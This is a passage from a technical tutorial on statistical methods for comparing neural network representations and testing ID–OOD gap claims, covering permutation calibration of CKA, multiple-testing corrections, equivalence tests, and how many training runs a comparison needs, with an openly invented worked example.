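2. Shuffle which caption goes with which image, using the same shuffle at every layer. Recompute all the similarities and keep the new maximum.
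3. Repeat step 2 $K$ times. They used between 200 and 500 shuffles.
4. Sort the $K+1$ maxima, including the observed one, and take the value at position $\lceil 0.95(K+1) \rceil$ as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st smallest.
5. Report the add-one p-value and the calibrated score

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the dependence between layers, so the shuffled maxima reflect the true size of the search. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work. When Gröger and colleagues tried this on simulated, unrelated models, the result still rose with the number of layers.

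Suppose a single pair of layers has a true CKA of 0.25 and the researcher has 1,024 inputs. With normal data, the procedure gives approximately:

| Width of both layers | CKA expected by chance | Measured CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The raw score more than doubles as the width increases, while the calibrated one recovers the true value in both cases. The recovery won't be this exact with real data, but Gröger and colleagues found that the correction still adapts to width. Among pretrained image networks tested on the same 1,024 images, the threshold rose with the combined width of the two networks (correlation 0.88). In simulations with unrelated representations, the method's false positive rate was at most 5%, as intended.

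### Re-testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original test with 1,024 images and their captions. They compared each of 12 language models with each of 17 image models (204 pairs) and took the maximum similarity over layers for each pair. The table shows how strongly the similarity correlates with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
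|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CKA from an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the trend in CKA therefore seems to come from width and depth, while the trend in shared neighbours remains after calibration. All 204 pairs were still significantly similar by either kind of measure. Calibration removed the evidence that CKA similarity grows with capability, but not the evidence that image and language models have something in common.

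CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which is sensitive to exact distances between close neighbours, gave the most striking false signal. Its raw values were near 1, but calibration reduced them to about zero, and most were not significant. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

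*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but disputes the emphasis on local neighbourhoods. It links all the inputs in each network by the shortest possible set of connections, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two networks share. This count reflects the structure of the whole dataset, and it also kept its upward trend after calibration. The trend weakened when the lengths of the shared links had to match as well, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. On this evidence, which inputs are related is more stable across networks than how far apart they are. ID–OOD gaps are built from distances, so they depend on the less stable property.

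The size of the drop from 0.86 to 0.45 is uncertain because the 204 pairs reuse 12 language models from only three families. With 12 independent models, a correlation of 0.45 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.81, so a fairly strong trend in CKA could remain. The drop across several related measures is stronger evidence for the overall conclusion than any one of these figures.

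Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true scale of similarity against which to check the calibrated scores. They also note that, as with any permutation test, the shuffles must be restricted when inputs are grouped.

### Searching over layers for an ID–OOD gap

An ID–OOD gap has no image–caption pairing to shuffle, but the same idea works with the ID and OOD labels:

1. Compute the gap at every layer.
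2. Shuffle the ID and OOD labels, giving each input the same new label at every layer, and recompute all the gaps. Repeat this $B$ times.
3. At each layer, take the observed gap and the $B$ shuffled ones together, subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Find the largest standardised gap across layers, first for the real labels and then for each shuffle. Compute the add-one p-value from these maxima.

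Step 3 is necessary because layers differ in scale and width. Without it, the layer with the largest activations could supply the maximum every time, whether or not its gap was unusual. If the researcher tried several distances or preprocessing methods, such as normalising the vectors or keeping only their principal components, they should take the maximum over every combination of layer, distance and preprocessing. They also have to redo any preprocessing that uses the labels for each shuffle.

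This label-shuffling procedure corrects for searching for a layer with a *large* gap. Someone who wants to show that a network is robust is more likely to search for a layer with a small gap, and shuffling labels can't correct for that because its null hypothesis is that no layer has a gap. In that case, the layer must be chosen using separate data or before the analysis.

The search can also produce false signals when the claim is that a gap predicts accuracy across networks. Suppose a researcher tries four distances at ten layers on 12 independently trained networks, which gives 40 possible signals. If the signals are independent of one another and unrelated to OOD accuracy, the strongest of the 40 correlations will exceed 0.67 in absolute value half the time. If the researcher had tested only one signal, a correlation of 0.67 across 12 networks would have a p-value of about 0.017. After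 correcting for the search, the strongest correlation would need to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

Real signals are correlated with one another, so the right threshold is usually lower than 0.81. A permutation test can find it by shuffling the OOD accuracies among the networks, recomputing all 40 correlations, and keeping the largest absolute value each time.

### Two kinds of correction

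A researcher who has a separate p-value for each choice and wants to know which ones to believe can use one of two common corrections. A *family-wise* correction limits the probability of even one false positive, while a *false-discovery* correction limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

Suppose we test for an ID–OOD difference at five layers with two distances, giving ten p-values. The largest three are 0.21, 0.46 and 0.74. The table shows the other seven, with the thresholds for two common methods, Holm's for family-wise errors and Benjamini and Hochberg's for false discoveries.

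| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |

Without correction, all seven are significant at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni's method, the simplest family-wise method, compares every p-value with 0.05/10 and accepts two results. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on until one fails, and accepts three. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the p-value at rank $i$ with $0.05i/10$, then accepts the largest one that passes and all smaller ones, which gives five results.

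A claim such as "the gap is significant at layer 8" needs a family-wise correction, because one false positive would make it wrong. False-discovery control suits a survey of many layers or models whose results will be tested further. Holm's method is valid under any dependence between tests, but the standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires independence or a certain kind of positive dependence. When tests are strongly related, as those on neighbouring layers usually are, a permutation test on the maximum statistic across layers tends to have more power than Holm's method because it accounts for that dependence.

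A network may have a gap on one OOD dataset and not on another. A practical approach is to run one maximum-based test per dataset, covering all layers and distances, and apply Holm's method to the resulting p-values.

The number of shuffles can also determine whether any result is significant. Gröger and colleagues used 500 shuffles, so the smallest p-value they could obtain was 1/501, or about 0.002. With Holm's family-wise correction for 204 model pairs, the first threshold is 0.05/204, or about 0.00025, so no pair could have been significant, however similar the models were. That correction would have required at least 4,079 shuffles per pair. They instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, under which all 204 results are significant if every p-value is below 0.05.

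### Layers that look equivalent until the data change

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that choosing a layer on ID data avoids the search. They trained more than 2,000 probes, small models that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is reliable. A probe scores 1 if it ranks the answers as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than chance. The table compares probes on two layers, averaged over two language models and three datasets.

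| Layer | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a mix of other datasets | Trained only on different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |

On ID data, probe performance differs by only 0.06 between layers. When the training data come from different tasks, the difference is 0.30, and the last layer is no better than chance. Most layers performed about equally well on ID data, but the early and final ones lost much more under a shift. Because these results are about probes, they don't establish which layer gives the most informative ID–OOD distance, but they do show that ID results can hide large differences between layers on OOD data.

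Stacey and colleagues used a single training seed for their main results, but they also checked how much the seed matters. On one dataset of science questions, with training on different tasks, the first seed gave scores of 0.35 for the middle layer and −0.33 for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over five seeds, the scores were 0.29 and −0.02. The middle layer was still better, but the difference shrank from 0.68 to 0.31. A search over layers with one seed per layer can therefore find a real pattern but greatly exaggerate its size.

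It is reasonable to choose a layer by its OOD performance if the researcher then tests it on OOD datasets that weren't used to choose it. But the same choice may not work for another model. Stacey and colleagues found that layers in or near the middle were more robust in five of the six language models they tested, but later layers did better in Qwen-2.5-3B.

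## How can one show that a gap is small, or smaller in one model than in another?

A test may find no significant gap because it used too few inputs. In the two-class example, the shift of 1 along the first coordinate is 0.71 times the standard deviation of both classes combined. With ten ID and ten OOD inputs, a two-sided t-test on that coordinate detects the shift only 32% of the time. A researcher would therefore report "no significant difference" about two times in three, even though the shift lowers accuracy by ten points. Reaching 80% power takes about 33 inputs in each group, even when the researcher already knows which coordinate to test.

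*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) notes that researchers often wrongly treat a nonsignificant difference as evidence of no difference, and recommends a procedure that puts the burden of proof on the claim of similarity.

### Two one-sided tests

Let $\Delta$ be a true difference and $\delta$ the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the difference is at least that large in one direction or the other, $|\Delta| \ge \delta$. The procedure, usually called TOST, has four steps:

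1. Fix $\delta$ before seeing the data.
2. Estimate the difference, $\hat\Delta$, and its standard error, SE.
3. Test $\Delta \le -\delta$ with $T_- = (\hat\Delta + \delta)/\text{SE}$, and $\Delta \ge \delta$ with $T_+ = (\hat\Delta - \delta)/\text{SE}$.
4. Take the larger of the two one-sided p-values, and declare equivalence if it is below 0.05.

Both tests have to reject, so running two of them needs no correction for multiple testing. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

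Suppose an activation has a standard deviation of 1, the margin is 0.3, and the OOD mean comes out 0.06 above the ID mean:

| | 20 inputs per side | 200 inputs per side |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.316 | 0.100 |
| p-value, ordinary test of no difference | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| $T_-$ and $T_+$ | 1.14 and −0.76 | 3.6 and −2.4 |
| p-value, equivalence test | 0.23 | 0.008 |
| 90% interval | −0.47 to 0.59 | −0.10 to 0.22 |

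Only the larger sample establishes equivalence. The ordinary test gives its higher p-value to the smaller sample, where the evidence of similarity is weaker.

A distance can't be negative, so showing that an ID–OOD gap is small takes only one test, against an upper bound. Showing that a signed quantity is close to zero, such as a shift along one direction or the difference between two models' gaps, takes two tests, one against a lower bound and one against an upper bound.

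### Choosing the margin

For a claim about robustness, one can start from the loss of accuracy one would tolerate, but that loss gives a margin for the distance only if one assumes a particular kind of shift. Suppose the tolerated loss is two points. In the two-class example, a shift of 0.41 along the first coordinate lowers accuracy by two points and has a squared Fréchet distance of 0.17. The distance is also 0.17 if the class means move towards each other, from ±1 to ±0.09, but accuracy then falls to 54%. A shift along the second coordinate doesn't lower accuracy, however large the distance. A researcher can apply several known shifts to labelled data, as Deng and Zheng did, and use as the margin the smallest distance at which any of them lowers accuracy by more than the tolerated loss. That margin is valid only for shifts of those kinds.

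If some OOD labels are available, it is better to test the drop in accuracy directly than to use the distance. The null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by at least the tolerance. Suppose ID accuracy is known to be 84%, the tolerance is five points, and the network gets 82% of a random OOD sample right. The 95% upper bound on the drop is 5.2 points with 400 labels and 4.0 points with 1,000, so only the larger sample is enough to reject the null hypothesis. The monitoring tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas and of *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* have the opposite null hypothesis, that no harm has occurred, so the absence of an alarm does not establish robustness.

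Some researchers base the margin on ordinary variation instead. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares the outputs of fine-tuned models with those of Llama 3. Its lowest tolerance, 0.0038, is the distance between Llama 3 and the same model run with different sampling settings. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of probe across ten language models, with a margin of 0.03, twice what it treats as normal variation among the best layers (0.015).

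The margin for calling an ID–OOD gap small could be the distance between two separate ID collections on which the network is known to perform equally well, such as scans from two machines on which it has the same accuracy. A gap within that margin is no larger than a difference already known to be harmless, though it could still lie in a more harmful direction. Random halves of one test set are a poor choice for setting the margin. Their true distance is zero, so the measured distance is all sampling error, and the margin shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

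### Kernel tests of equivalence

Liu and Gandy provide two tests of the null hypothesis that the MMD is at least $\theta$. The first relies on a normal approximation and declares equivalence when

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}\left(\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 - \theta^2\right)}{\hat\sigma} < -1.645,$$

where $N$ is the total number of inputs and $\hat\sigma$ estimates the standard deviation of the scaled estimate. It extends a 2023 test by Chen and others (not the group behind the new Fréchet estimator) to samples of unequal size. The approximation breaks down when the margin is small, because the estimate is far from normally distributed when the two distributions nearly match. In an experiment that mixed handwritten threes into a set of ones, this test declared equivalence too often when the true distance was at or above the margin.

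The second test avoids the approximation. If $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ are the two samples, the triangle inequality gives

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) \le \text{MMD}(P,\hat P) + \text{MMD}(\hat P,\hat Q) + \text{MMD}(\hat Q,Q).$$

The middle term is the measured distance and the other two are sampling errors. Randomly reweighting the inputs many times gives an estimate of the 95th percentile of the summed errors. One declares equivalence if the measured distance plus this percentile is below $\theta$. This test controlled the rate of false equivalence claims in Liu and Gandy's experiments, but it has less power.

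Both tests assume independent inputs, so they don't suit frames from one video or images from a few patients. The proofs also assume that the two sample sizes grow in proportion, and they guarantee the error rate only as the samples become large. A bounded kernel, such as the Gaussian, satisfies the remaining conditions. The researcher should fix the kernel width along with the margin, because an MMD of 0.1 means different things at different widths. If the median heuristic sets the width from the test data, the meaning of the margin changes with the data.

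The second test is very demanding in high dimensions. With 512 independent coordinates, 1,000 inputs from each distribution and a kernel width equal to the typical distance between points, each sampling error is about 0.02. The measured MMD between identical distributions is about 0.03, because this version of the estimate is biased upwards. The test therefore can't establish equivalence for any margin below about 0.07, which is the MMD produced by a shift of nearly three standard deviations along a single coordinate. In the two-class example, such a shift would leave accuracy close to chance. Testing only the nine directions that can affect a ten-class prediction lowers the smallest shift that the test can rule out to roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

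Liu and Gandy also propose choosing $\theta$ from the data as the smallest margin at which the test has a chosen power, such as 80% when the distributions are identical. This helps show what a researcher can establish with a given sample. It is an awkward way to set the margin, though, because a researcher with fewer inputs gets a wider margin and can declare equivalence just as often. Lakens allows such a margin as a fallback when there is no practical basis for choosing one.

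One can also reverse the hypotheses and make closeness the null, $D \le \theta$. This is called tolerant testing, and *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) covers its theory. A rejection establishes that the gap is larger than the margin $\theta$, which is more informative than a rejection of exact equality. But a failure to reject is still no evidence that the gap is small.

### Why raw gaps in two networks are not comparable

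In the one-dimensional example, making the activations ten times larger raised the squared Fréchet distance a hundredfold without changing any predictions. Ordinary training does not fix this scale. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so $\text{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\alpha$. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that each hidden unit can therefore have its own scale, which its outgoing weights offset exactly.

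Dividing by the overall scale is therefore not enough. Suppose two units each have a variance of 1, and the ID and OOD means differ by 0.5 in the first unit only. The squared shift divided by the total variance is 0.25/2, or 0.125. If the first unit's activations are ten times larger, the ratio becomes 25/101, or 0.25. If the second unit's are ten times larger instead, the ratio becomes 0.25/101, or 0.0025, which is a hundred times smaller even though the networks behave identically.

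*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes other changes that don't affect the output. One can duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Doing this to every unit doubles the squared Fréchet distance. One can also add a unit whose outgoing weights are zero and whose incoming weights are arbitrary, which can add a gap of any size.

| Remedy | What it cancels | What it discards |
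|---|---|---|
| Scale every vector to length 1 | Overall scale | Vector length |
| Whiten with the ID covariance | Any invertible linear change | Which directions vary most |
| Divide by the ID–ID distance | Overall scale | The absolute size of the gap |
| Train an ID/OOD classifier | Any invertible linear change, if the classifier is linear and unregularised | Differences in size among large gaps |
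| Use a shared external encoder | All differences between feature spaces | The networks' own representations |

Scaling vectors to length 1 can improve the detection of OOD inputs. Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis score systematically misclassified OOD inputs with short vectors as ID, and that normalisation allowed it to detect them. Normalisation is less satisfactory for comparing networks, because it does not change the units' relative scales and it removes length, which may differ between ID and OOD inputs.

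Whitening transforms the features so that the ID data have a variance of 1 in every direction. *AdvFD* (2026) uses whitening to make the Fréchet distance independent of the scale and axes of the features. After whitening, the squared shift in the two-unit example is 0.25 at every scale. But whitening gives directions with hardly any variance the same weight as the main ones, and those small variances are hard to estimate from few inputs.

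*HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) tested the ratio on six image encoders, five of them trained on tissue slides. The squared Fréchet distance between two halves of the same collection, with 25,000 images in each half, ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 across encoders. Dividing each encoder's distance between this collection and a public one by its within-collection distance reduced the relative spread across encoders (the standard deviation divided by the mean) from 0.99 to 0.42. Subtracting the within-collection distance, as one would to correct for bias, reduced the spread by only 2–3%, because subtraction doesn't remove differences in scale between encoders.

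The ratios for the public collection still fell into two groups, at 16 to 17 times the baseline for three encoders and 7 to 8 times for the other three. Bhat and colleagues conclude that the second group is less sensitive to differences between collections. That may be right, but those three encoders also had the largest baselines. The baseline is finite-sample bias, which depends on the features' scale and also on how evenly they spread over their dimensions. A low ratio could therefore come from a large bias rather than a small gap.

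The ratio also depends on the sample size. In the earlier example, with a true distance of 5 and a bias of $30{,}000/n$, the ratio is $8/3 \approx 2.7$ with 10,000 inputs and $6.5/1.5 \approx 4.3$ with 20,000. A better measure subtracts the baseline to remove the bias, then divides by something that doesn't shrink with sample size, such as the total ID variance. If the units may differ in scale, each should be standardised first.

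A classifier-based distance such as the proxy A-distance is easy to compare across networks because it always runs from 0 to 2, but it levels off quickly as the gap grows. For two normal distributions five standard deviations apart, the proxy A-distance is already 1.98, so a network with twice that gap can score at most 0.02 higher. Layer width also affects the distance, because a classifier in a wide layer needs more training inputs to do equally well.

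A shared encoder cannot show that one classifier has a smaller gap than another, because both receive the same ID and OOD images and the encoder would give them exactly the same gap. Researchers do use one to compare image generators, computing the Fréchet distance in a fixed network such as Inception, CLIP or DINOv2, as Lee and Kim describe. This works because each generator produces its own images. A shared encoder can also help with language models, because their answers differ, and Rauba and colleagues embedded those answers with a separate model.

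None of the feature-based remedies deals with the added unit that has no outgoing weights. Whitening preserves the gap in that unit, and an ID/OOD classifier can use the unit. Measuring the gap in the class scores would exclude the unit, but would also ignore everything else about the hidden layers.

### Tests of relative similarity

There is a ready-made test for which of two distributions lies closer to a third. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, compare a reference sample $X$ with samples $Y$ and $Z$ from two image generators. The null hypothesis is that $Y$ is at least as close to $X$ as $Z$ is, and the p-value is

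$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2(X,Y) - \widehat{\text{MMD}}^2(X,Z)}{\sqrt{v_{XY} + v_{XZ} - 2c}}\right),$$

where $v_{XY}$ and $v_{XZ}$ are the variances of the two estimates and $c$ is their covariance. Both estimates use the same reference sample, so their errors are related. Taking this into account gave the test more power than splitting the reference sample in two. Neither $Y$ nor $Z$ may have exactly the same distribution as $X$, because the normal approximation would then fail.

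The formula uses one reference sample and one kernel, so all the representations must lie in the same space. Two networks map the same ID inputs to different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so they have no reference sample in common. The test can therefore establish that sketches lie further from photographs than paintings do within network A, but not that sketches lie further from photographs in A than in B.

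Even in one space, which of two distributions is closer to a reference can depend on the kernel. Suppose the reference is $N(0,1)$ and the two distributions are $N(0.5,1)$, which has a shifted mean, and $N(0,0.25)$, which has half the standard deviation. With a Gaussian kernel of width 10, their squared MMDs from the reference are 0.0024 and 0.00004, so the second is closer. With a width of 0.1, they are 0.0085 and 0.032, so the first is closer. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Anchor-based Maximum Discrepancy for Relative Similarity Testing*, point out that someone who states the hypothesis first can then find a kernel that supports it. They jointly choose the kernel and the hypothesis about which distribution is closer on one part of the data, and run the test on another.

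Zhou and colleagues applied their method to a ResNet-50 and four variants of ImageNet, and report that it can identify, without labels, the variants on which the network loses less accuracy. They checked this against accuracy drops that include an implausible 75 points on ImageNet-V2, a set collected to imitate the original, on which a ResNet-50 normally loses 10 to 15 points. If that figure is wrong, the reported agreement between distance and accuracy is also wrong.

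### How many training runs a comparison needs

Once the gaps can be compared across networks, a claim about two training methods requires several runs of each. The number of runs limits how small the p-value of a permutation test can be, just as the number of patients did. If the runs are paired, for example by starting both from the same pretrained model, the test randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference instead of shuffling labels among all the runs.

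| Design | Possible relabellings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 runs against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 pairs | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 pairs | 64 | 0.031 |

A comparison of three runs with three others can never be significant at the 0.05 level. Comparing one trained network with one untrained network, as Khaitan and Banerjee do, doesn't allow a significance test, and extra checkpoints from the same run don't count as additional runs.

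Four runs per method is the minimum for a significant result, but a test that small often misses a real difference. The result is significant only if every run of one method has a larger gap than every run of the other. If the methods' true averages differ by two standard deviations of the variation between runs, this happens about 49% of the time. With six pairs, all six differences must have the same sign, which happens 35% of the time when the average difference equals one standard deviation of the differences.

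Showing that two methods are *equivalent* usually takes more runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the number per method. With a standard deviation $\tau$ between runs and no true difference, 80% power requires roughly

$$n \ge \frac{2\tau^2(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

They applied it to an earlier comparison by Knopov of two ways of training an image classifier, with two runs of each. The outcome was how well each network separated ID from OOD images, measured as the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image. The methods differed by 0.0056, within the margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval extended beyond the margin on both sides, from −0.032 to 0.043. If the true difference is zero and $\tau = 0.0080$, the formula gives 11 runs per method, or 12 after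 a correction for small samples. In simulations with two runs per method, as in the original experiment, the test established equivalence about 3% of the time. If the true difference were 0.0056, it would take about 42 runs per method.

Halving the equivalence margin roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The variation between runs matters just as much, and it differs widely between tasks. Among 25 BERT models, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.002 on one language task and 0.061 on another. Showing that two methods are equivalent to within one percentage point would take about five runs per method on the first task and 636 on the second.

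The formula's weak point is $\tau$, which a researcher has to estimate from a pilot. With two runs per method, the estimate is so uncertain that Knopov's comparison could require anywhere from four runs to thousands. Knopov and Shvai tried a pilot of five runs per method on 1,000 small networks that differed only in seed. Planning from the pilot's estimate gave a power of 60–66% instead of the intended 80%. Planning from an upper confidence bound on the variance gave 78–80% but required about 50% more runs. They also warn that if a small share of runs fail completely, five runs will often include no failure, and a researcher may then wrongly conclude from the test that two methods are equivalent.

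Pairing networks by seed doesn't always reduce the number of runs needed. In two of the comparisons, networks trained with the same seed had negatively correlated accuracies, so a paired comparison would have needed more runs than one with independent seeds.

### Variation over inputs and variation over runs

If every run has its own random test set, the variance of a run's result is $\tau^2 = \sigma^2 + v$. The $\sigma^2$ part comes from training, and only more runs can average it out. The $v$ part comes from the choice of test inputs and shrinks as the test set grows. In Knopov's comparison, $v$ was about 14% of the estimated total, so even unlimited test images would have reduced the number of runs needed by only one or two.

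A bootstrap that resamples images but keeps the trained networks fixed leaves out the variance between runs, $\sigma^2$. When Knopov and Shvai simulated this with a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, its 95% intervals contained the true difference between methods only about 53% of the time, and adding runs did not help. Resampling both runs and images raised the coverage to 84% with two runs per method, and to about 95% with five to eight.

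Usually all runs share one test set. The spread between runs then already includes whatever input noise affects the comparison, so adding $v$ counts that noise twice. For one of the BERT tasks, this error would have raised the requirement from five runs per method to 20. The result also applies only to that test set. If method A happens to suit those particular images, every new run will repeat the advantage. More runs would then estimate the advantage more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether it holds for other images from the same source. Testing that requires resampling the images or using a new test set.

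## What should a general validation procedure contain?

A procedure for testing a robustness claim that rests on a distance has nine steps, whatever the distance and the model:

1. State the claim and the quantity it concerns.
2. Name the population of models and shifts.
3. Choose the layer, distance and preprocessing on development data, then fix them.
4. Choose the null hypothesis and the unit of replication.
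5. Run negative and positive controls.
6. Calculate the power.
7. Run the test, correcting for any choices made on the same data.
8. Measure accuracy on shifts that played no part in the earlier steps.
9. Report effect sizes with intervals, whether or not the tests rejected.

The first six steps come before the main results because a researcher who has seen the results can adjust any of these steps, often without noticing, until the claim holds.

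This example and its results are invented. A laboratory trains ResNet-50 networks to recognise ten kinds of animal in wildlife-camera photographs. Its new training method, Align, penalises differences in mean and covariance between the representations of photographs from different training cameras. The laboratory claims that Align makes representations shift-invariant (distributed the same way whatever the source) and so makes networks more robust.

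### The claim and its population

The laboratory claims that Align shrinks the ID–OOD gap, that it raises OOD accuracy, and that the smaller gap causes the higher accuracy. Comparing Align with ordinary training can test the first two claims. It can't establish the third, because Align might raise accuracy in another way, such as by discouraging networks from memorising their training photographs.

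The two quantities are the differences between the methods in gap and in accuracy, each averaged over the held-out shifts. Align doubles the training time, so the laboratory decides that a gain of less than two percentage points would not be worthwhile.

The population of models consists of new training runs of this network on these photographs. The shifts are changes in camera, weather, light and place. The laboratory uses seven for development (blur, noise, fog, dusk, snow, compression and a wide-angle lens) and holds out three (a new region, a new make of camera, and infrared photographs taken at night). A colleague keeps the held-out photographs until the laboratory has settled everything else.

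This precaution matters because even limited access to OOD labels can change results. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods meant to improve OOD accuracy, on seven image collections. Using OOD labels to choose the settings for ordinary training raised its average accuracy from 67.0% to 68.9%. Without those labels, none of the eight methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers disclose and limit any such use of OOD labels, and they themselves tried only 20 combinations of settings per method and always used the final checkpoint.

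### Fixing the measure

The laboratory trains four pilot pairs of networks, one network in each pair with Align and one without. It tries four layers and three distances on the seven development shifts, and chooses the combination whose gap best tracks the loss of accuracy. This turns out to be a standardised shift in the penultimate layer:

$$g = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{(\bar x_j - \bar y_j)^2 - s_{x,j}^2/n - s_{y,j}^2/m}{s_{x,j}^2}.$$

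Here $\bar x_j$ and $\bar y_j$ are the average activations of unit $j$ on $n$ ID and $m$ OOD photographs, $s_{x,j}^2$ and $s_{y,j}^2$ are the corresponding variances, and $d$ is the number of units that vary. The subtracted terms remove the bias from finite samples, and dividing by the ID variance cancels each unit's scale. A gap of 0.12 means that a typical unit shifts by about a third of a standard deviation.

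The pilot networks then drop out of the study, since they can't fairly test a measure chosen to suit them.

Preprocessing can decide the result. Leutenegger had earlier reported that an untrained image network matched activity in the primary visual cortex better than a trained one. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) repeated this comparison with brain scans, using different ways of normalising the data and measuring distance. On the original dataset, the untrained network was clearly ahead in five of 28 analyses and clearly behind in nine, and the other 14 were inconclusive. Removing the scanning session's average response pattern was alone enough to cut the untrained network's original advantage from 0.030 to 0.005.

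Hardware can matter too. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) built graphs of which internal features of a language model are active together. Rebuilding a graph on a different type of graphics processor changed it about as much as retraining the model with a new seed. The laboratory therefore computes all its gaps on one type of processor.

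### The null hypothesis and the unit of replication

The claim is about a training method, so the unit of analysis is the training run. The laboratory will train six new pairs of models, using the same seed and order of photographs within each pair. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends such pairing because it usually increases statistical power, although Knopov and Shvai found exceptions.

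The null hypothesis is that Align makes no difference, so the laboratory can use the sign-flip test for paired runs. With six pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.031. Leutenegger used five seeds and a one-sided test, which has the same minimum (1/32). A one-sided test is legitimate only if the researcher chose the direction beforehand.

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, recommends the same sign-flip test for small improvements but tries it with only three pairs. Three pairs have eight sign patterns, so the smallest exact p-value is 0.25. On a news-classification task, a gain of about one point had a p-value of 0.003 in an ordinary unpaired t-test and about 0.24 in the sign-flip test. Du regards this caution as a safeguard against exaggerated claims, but three pairs are too few for the test to provide evidence either way, because it can't reject the null hypothesis whatever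 the data look like.

### Controls

The laboratory runs its controls on the development photographs, using the pilot networks and a few networks trained for the purpose. For comparison, the ordinary pilot networks have an average gap of 0.11 on the development shifts.

| Control (invented results) | Loss of accuracy or accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two random halves of the ID photographs | No loss | 0.000 |
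| Untrained networks, development shifts | 10% accuracy (chance) | 0.05 |
| Networks trained on random labels, development shifts | 10% accuracy (chance) | 0.07 |
| Weak, medium and strong noise | Losses of 2, 8 and 20 points | 0.01, 0.04 and 0.11 |
| Slight colour tint | No loss | 0.06 |

Comparing the ID halves confirms that the bias correction works, which is worth checking for each measure separately. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared networks after mismatching their inputs, which should have removed any similarity. Three measures passed an automatic check, but Bures similarity, which the check did not cover, still gave values of 0.264 to 0.294.

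The untrained networks have a smaller gap than the trained ones, though they can't recognise any animals. A small gap by itself therefore isn't a sign of robustness, and the laboratory can compare gaps only between networks with similar ID accuracy. Untrained networks often score well on measures that seem to reflect learning. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a simple model scored 0.586 when predicting how drug-like a molecule was from a trained network's activations, and 0.581 when using an untrained network's. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained versions of 79 architectures shared far more structure than expected by chance.

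A network trained on random labels has learned something, but nothing that connects images to their classes, so using it as a control tests something different from using an untrained network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into simpler features. In some controls, researchers freeze part of the autoencoder at random values but train the rest. These controls scored 0.87 on one test of interpretability, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. Because much of each control was still learned, the small difference doesn't show that learning is unimportant.

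The procedure also needs controls that can fail. Du's no-improvement control compares two identical training procedures, but every difference was exactly zero, as one would expect when both members of a pair share a seed, so the control can't show how often the test produces false positives. A better control would give the two identical procedures different seeds.

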